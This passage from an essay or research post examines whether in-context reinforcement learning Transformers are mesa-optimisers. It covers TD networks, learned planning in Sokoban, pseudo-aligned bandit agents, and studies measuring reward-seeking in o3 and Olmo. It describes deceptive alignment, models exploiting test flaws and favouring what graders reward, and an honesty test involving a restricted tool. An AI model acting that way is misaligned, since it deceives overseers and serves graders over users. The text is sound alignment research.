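Research on Transformers has since used "mesa-optimiser" more specifically, to mean a network whose forward pass descends some inner loss on the data in its context. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues (2023) trained Transformers to predict the next element of synthetic sequences. They found that the trained networks contained a second learning algorithm, which adjusted the predictions as the sequence went on and corresponded to gradient-based optimisation of an objective.

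A small case shows what that involves. Suppose each vector in a sequence is a fixed matrix times the one before, $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$, and each sequence has its own $W$. A natural inner loss is the squared error of a guess $\hat W$ on the sequence so far, $\tfrac12\sum_i\|x_{i+1}-\hat Wx_i\|^2$. One gradient step from $\hat W=0$, with step size $\eta$, gives $\hat W=\eta\sum_i x_{i+1}x_i^\top$, and the prediction for the next vector is

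$$\hat Wx_t=\eta\sum_i x_{i+1}\,(x_i^\top x_t).$$

A single layer of linear attention can compute this sum, with $x_i^\top x_t$ as the attention score. The sum has the same form as the first TD update, with later vectors in place of rewards.

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that training one linear layer under gradient flow finds this solution, provided that the data meet a certain condition. In general, the trained layer doesn't perform plain gradient descent on the least-squares loss. Even when it does, its predictions recover the true sequence only under a stronger condition on the data. So ordinary training can provably produce mesa-optimisation in this sense, but the proof covers a small class of problems.

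In this usage, a network can count as a mesa-optimiser by fitting a regression, without choosing actions or pursuing a goal in the world. This is far from what worried Hubinger and colleagues.

### The dispute over learning and search

In 2020, Adam Scholl wrote a forum post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, about the early recurrent networks. Botvinick, a neuroscientist then at DeepMind, had argued that when RL trains a network with memory on a series of related tasks, a learning algorithm will arise in the network by itself. Many readers took this as evidence that mesa-optimisation would be common.

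Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the result follows from basic RL theory, since the best policy for an unknown bandit has to depend on past rewards. This is the Bayes-optimality argument from earlier, which shows that a good policy adapts but not how it adapts. Evan Hubinger agreed that the result wasn't new evidence for mesa-optimisation, because it gave no information about the network's internal structure.

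I think Shah and Hubinger were right about this evidence. The four-entry table plays the two-armed bandit perfectly and adapts to its context, but it runs no search. If adapting to context were enough to make an agent a mesa-optimiser, almost any capable agent would be one, and the term would mean no more than "capable".

Others thought that the focus on search left out too much. Abram Demski had already distinguished two kinds of optimisation in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process, such as a search algorithm, can try many options and get feedback on each. A control process, such as a thermostat, steers one situation as it unfolds. Demski pointed out that the 2019 definition covers selection but not control, and preferred not to reserve the word "optimisation" for either.

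Demski later applied the distinction to trained networks, contrasting mesa-searchers with mesa-controllers. A controller needn't plan ahead, but one that runs an RL algorithm internally could still find new, effective behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, so it may be more dangerous than it sounds. Demski didn't know whether the networks in Scholl's post had learned such an algorithm or only a very good model of their training tasks. We do know the algorithm that the in-context TD network runs, so we can apply the definitions to it directly.

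### Does the TD network optimise anything?

The network carries a single set of value estimates through its layers and never compares it with alternatives. That alone doesn't rule it out as a mesa-optimiser, since ordinary gradient descent doesn't compare alternatives either, and Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers. The main difficulty in calling it one is finding an objective that the network represents.

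The best candidate for the network's objective is the size of the TD errors, which are stored in the bottom row of the prompt. With exact transition probabilities, the largest error shrinks at every layer, going from 1 to 0.25 to 0.125 in the two-state example. But every method that converges makes some quantity shrink. For example, a calculator can find the square root of 2 by repeatedly replacing a guess $x$ with the average of $x$ and $2/x$. If the first guess is 2, the gap between $x^2$ and 2 falls from 2 to 0.25 to 0.007. Few people would call this calculator a mesa-optimiser. The TD network also solves a set of equations by repeated correction, and no part of it computes an overall score or uses one to choose between estimates.

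The narrower definition gives even stranger results. As Wang, Blaser and colleagues stress, TD isn't a gradient descent algorithm. On some tasks, however, its average update happens to be a gradient. In the two-state process, A's estimate affects B's update exactly as much as B's affects A's. The layers therefore perform gradient descent on

$$\tfrac12 w^\top(I-\gamma K)w-r^\top w,$$

where $K$ holds the transition probabilities and $r$ the rewards. This function falls from 0 to −0.625 after one layer and −0.719 after two, and its minimum is −0.75. In the circle of three states, no such function exists. The weights are the same in both cases, and only the prompt differs.

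| Network and task | Does the forward pass descend a fixed loss? |
|---|---|
| One layer of TD, any task | Yes, the squared error in predicting immediate reward |
| Several layers of TD, two-state process | Yes, the function above |
| Several layers of TD, three-state circle | No |
| Residual gradient weights, any task | Yes, the squared TD error |

By this test, adding a second layer can stop a network from being a mesa-optimiser, and changing two blocks of $Q$ can make it one again. These differences matter for the mathematics of convergence, but they don't seem to matter for safety, because all three networks estimate values.

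The network isn't a mesa-controller either. It corrects errors, much as a thermostat does, but these are errors in its own estimates, and its outputs don't affect the process it describes.

### Reversing the rewards

The network's target depends on the rewards in its context. In the two-state example, changing A's reward from 1 to −1 while keeping the weights fixed negates every output. The estimates for A and B after one layer are now −1 and 0 instead of 1 and 0. After two layers they are −1.25 and −0.25, and they converge to −1.5 and −0.5.

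This happens for any task, because the attention scores depend only on the features, and the layers add up multiples of the entries in the reward row. The network therefore has no stored preference for any state or outcome.

The weights store the rule that the numbers in the bottom row are the ones to predict. If someone put temperatures there, the network would estimate discounted future temperature. An agent that acted on such estimates would in effect have an objective defined by a position in the input. It would pursue whatever quantity appeared there, whether or not the numbers were accurate.

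Hubinger and colleagues draw a related distinction between two ways a mesa-optimiser could be robustly aligned. Training could build the base objective into it, or its objective could refer to information about the base objective in its input. A learner that takes its target from the context resembles the second case. Correcting the reward record then corrects the behaviour, but corrupting the record corrupts the behaviour too.

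### What changes with Q-learning

In-context Q-learning comes closer to the 2019 definition because its update compares actions. Suppose two actions end an episode with rewards of 2 and 1. Q-learning passes the larger value, 2, back to the previous state. If the rewards are changed to −2 and −1, Q-learning passes back −1 and prefers the other action, whereas TD on a fixed policy would only change the sign of its estimates.

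Comparing actions by the values the network has estimated from the context is a small search. But in Mo and colleagues' construction, an outside program takes the actions, so the optimiser is arguably the network and the program together. The designers also built the comparison into the architecture and trained the network to match Q-learning's updates. Hubinger and colleagues use the term meta-optimisation, rather than mesa-optimisation, for cases where the task itself is to optimise. They were worried about optimisation that appears because it helps with some other task.

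RL² is a better test of that worry because it trained only on reward. One could swap wins and losses in the input of a bandit network with frozen weights. If the network acts to increase its reward input, it should drift towards the arm that actually wins least often. A simple rule such as "repeat what worked" could also produce this result, so the test would show what the network's behaviour is directed at, but not whether the network searches.

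### Networks that learn to plan

The best evidence of learned search comes from a different kind of network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network trained to play Sokoban. In this game, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The training was model-free, with no built-in planning algorithm and no model of the game.

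Bush and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the network's activations. For each square of the board, the classifiers predicted which way the agent would next step onto it and which way the agent would next push a box off it. Together these predictions formed a plan for the level, and the plan often became more accurate when the network had extra computing steps before its first move. When they edited the activations to insert a different plan, the agent tended to follow it. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, as in bidirectional search, a standard method.

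*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how a Sokoban network plans. The network stored planned moves in specific channels of its hidden state, each of which represented one direction. Its weights extended these moves into paths, one square at a time. When a path hit an obstacle, a negative signal travelled back along it and erased the last few steps, which let another path take over.

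The Sokoban network's planning is much closer to what Hubinger and colleagues described than anything in the TD network. The Sokoban network builds candidate plans, abandons bad ones and acts on those that remain. It's less clear whether it has an explicit objective function, because the aim of joining boxes to targets could be built into the way the paths grow.

Search and in-context learning are separate abilities. The Sokoban network plans, but its game's rules and goal never change, so it doesn't have to learn a new task. The TD network learns about a new task but doesn't plan actions. Fang and Rajan's maze networks learned new tasks and chose good actions, apparently without tracing a route when they had to act.

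Theory gives some help in inferring an agent's internal structure from its behaviour, but it concerns world models more than objectives. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) discusses a theorem by Richens and coauthors about agents that can observe the whole state of their environment. If such an agent follows a deterministic policy and performs well enough on every goal in a rich family of multi-step tasks, it must contain a good estimate of the transition probabilities. Broad competence can therefore require a world model, but success at a narrow task doesn't, since always taking the same action may be enough. We can't infer from either result which goal an agent would pursue when nobody gives it one.

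### What a minimiser leaves open

The hypothesis about minimisers bears on inner alignment because the loss measures performance only on the training tasks. Any two networks that behave identically on those tasks have the same loss, however differently they behave on others.

Value prediction provides a simple example. Suppose every training task has the transition probabilities of the two-state process, and only the rewards vary. A single layer with the preconditioner described earlier then gives exact values. On a new task where each state always leads back to itself, with the same rewards and discount factor, the true values are 2 and 0, but this network still outputs 1.5 and 0.5. A deep in-context TD network would converge to 2 and 0. Training would not favour the TD network, because its training loss would be slightly higher than the single layer's at any finite depth and would equal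 it only in the limit of infinite depth.

That is a failure of competence, since the network gives wrong answers. Pseudo-alignment is more worrying because the network stays competent. Suppose a bandit has a light that flashes whenever an arm gives a reward, and the agent observes both the light and the reward. One network repeats arms that gave rewards, and another repeats arms that made the light flash. Both earn the same reward in training. Then they face a new machine whose light flashes on losing pulls. The second network explores as efficiently as before, learns from its context which arm makes the light flash, and keeps pulling a losing arm.

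In-context learning makes this version of the red-door problem worse in one respect, because the second network can learn how to get the wrong thing on a new machine even if its old habits don't work there. Both networks could be global minimisers, so we couldn't tell which one we had from a proof that training reaches a global minimiser.

### Reward-seeking in a large language model

An experiment on a much larger model suggests that something like this ambiguity occurs in practice. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether RL teaches a language model to do what its grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want. The two usually coincide, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

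They separated them by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which graders reward a certain coding style and another party, such as the user, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the model follows the grader, the copies should differ in how often they use the style. For example, if the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores both parties would have a gap of about zero.

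Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from one RL run without safety training. The grader gap tended to rise during training. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the gap stayed near zero. In two honesty tests, the late version's behaviour also depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one of these tests, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and was then given a task it couldn't finish without that tool.

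They also checked the measure on models whose behaviour they already knew. For a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its tests, the average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. This makes it more plausible that the measure works as intended.

The finding may not generalise to all RL training. Vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so the two results don't conflict, but they are evidence that RL doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

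Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines reward-seeking as actively reasoning about what would be rewarded and acting accordingly. This is also different from reading rewards in the context. Meinke contrasts reward-seeking with the behaviour of a well-known agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points, exploiting its reward without any concept of a reward model. The in-context TD network has no such concept either. It uses the reward row because its weights multiply those entries, and it has no beliefs about who supplied them.

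### Variety may favour general strategies, good or bad

Training on varied tasks seems to favour in-context learning over memorised answers, and it may favour reward-seeking for much the same reason. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied environments favour strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward.

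The arithmetic is similar to that of the 2019 model. If 10,000 training episodes are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be practised in 1,000 episodes. If the episodes are spread over 1,000 environments, the trick can be practised in only ten, while a strategy that works everywhere can be practised in all 10,000 in both cases.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, adds a trade-off between variety and how common reward-seeking is at the start of RL. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, enough variety can make it dominant by the end. The boundary between cases where it becomes dominant and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* puts more emphasis on the start, because behaviour that is already common gets more practice and so grows faster. On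 this view, what a model learns before RL can decide which of several equally rewarded strategies becomes dominant.

The general strategy needn't be reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. These motivations are hard to tell apart by training performance, as are the two bandit networks.

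### How much do the proofs bear on inner alignment?

I think the proofs about in-context TD bear only slightly on the risks of mesa-optimisation. They concern a network that predicts but never acts, takes its target from the prompt and has no model of its own training. The most serious failure that Hubinger and colleagues discuss is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect a different objective. That requires an objective that extends beyond the current input and some understanding of how training would change that objective, and a three-layer linear network has neither for any choice of $P$ and $Q$.

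The experiments support the concern more than the theorems do. Training only on value predictions repeatedly produced a general procedure that nobody had specified in the loss. This makes it more plausible that larger networks acquire general procedures in the same way, including some their designers would not want. But researchers could recognise the procedure here because they had already worked out weights that implement it, and they have nothing comparable for a large agent.

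Memory is another reason to study agents that learn from context. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model with memory across episodes could learn about the base objective faster than training corrects the model's own objective. In 2019 they called an architecture with such memory "completely hypothetical". RL² and the language model that Jiang and colleagues trained had memory across episodes within a single task. Neither is known to have used this memory to learn how its training worked.

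The bandit with the flashing light would be an easy way to test inner alignment in a network that learns from context. One could train RL² agents with the light and the reward always in agreement, then make them disagree at test time and see which one the agents learn to pursue. Varying how often the two disagree during training would show how much disagreement the agents need before they follow the reward.
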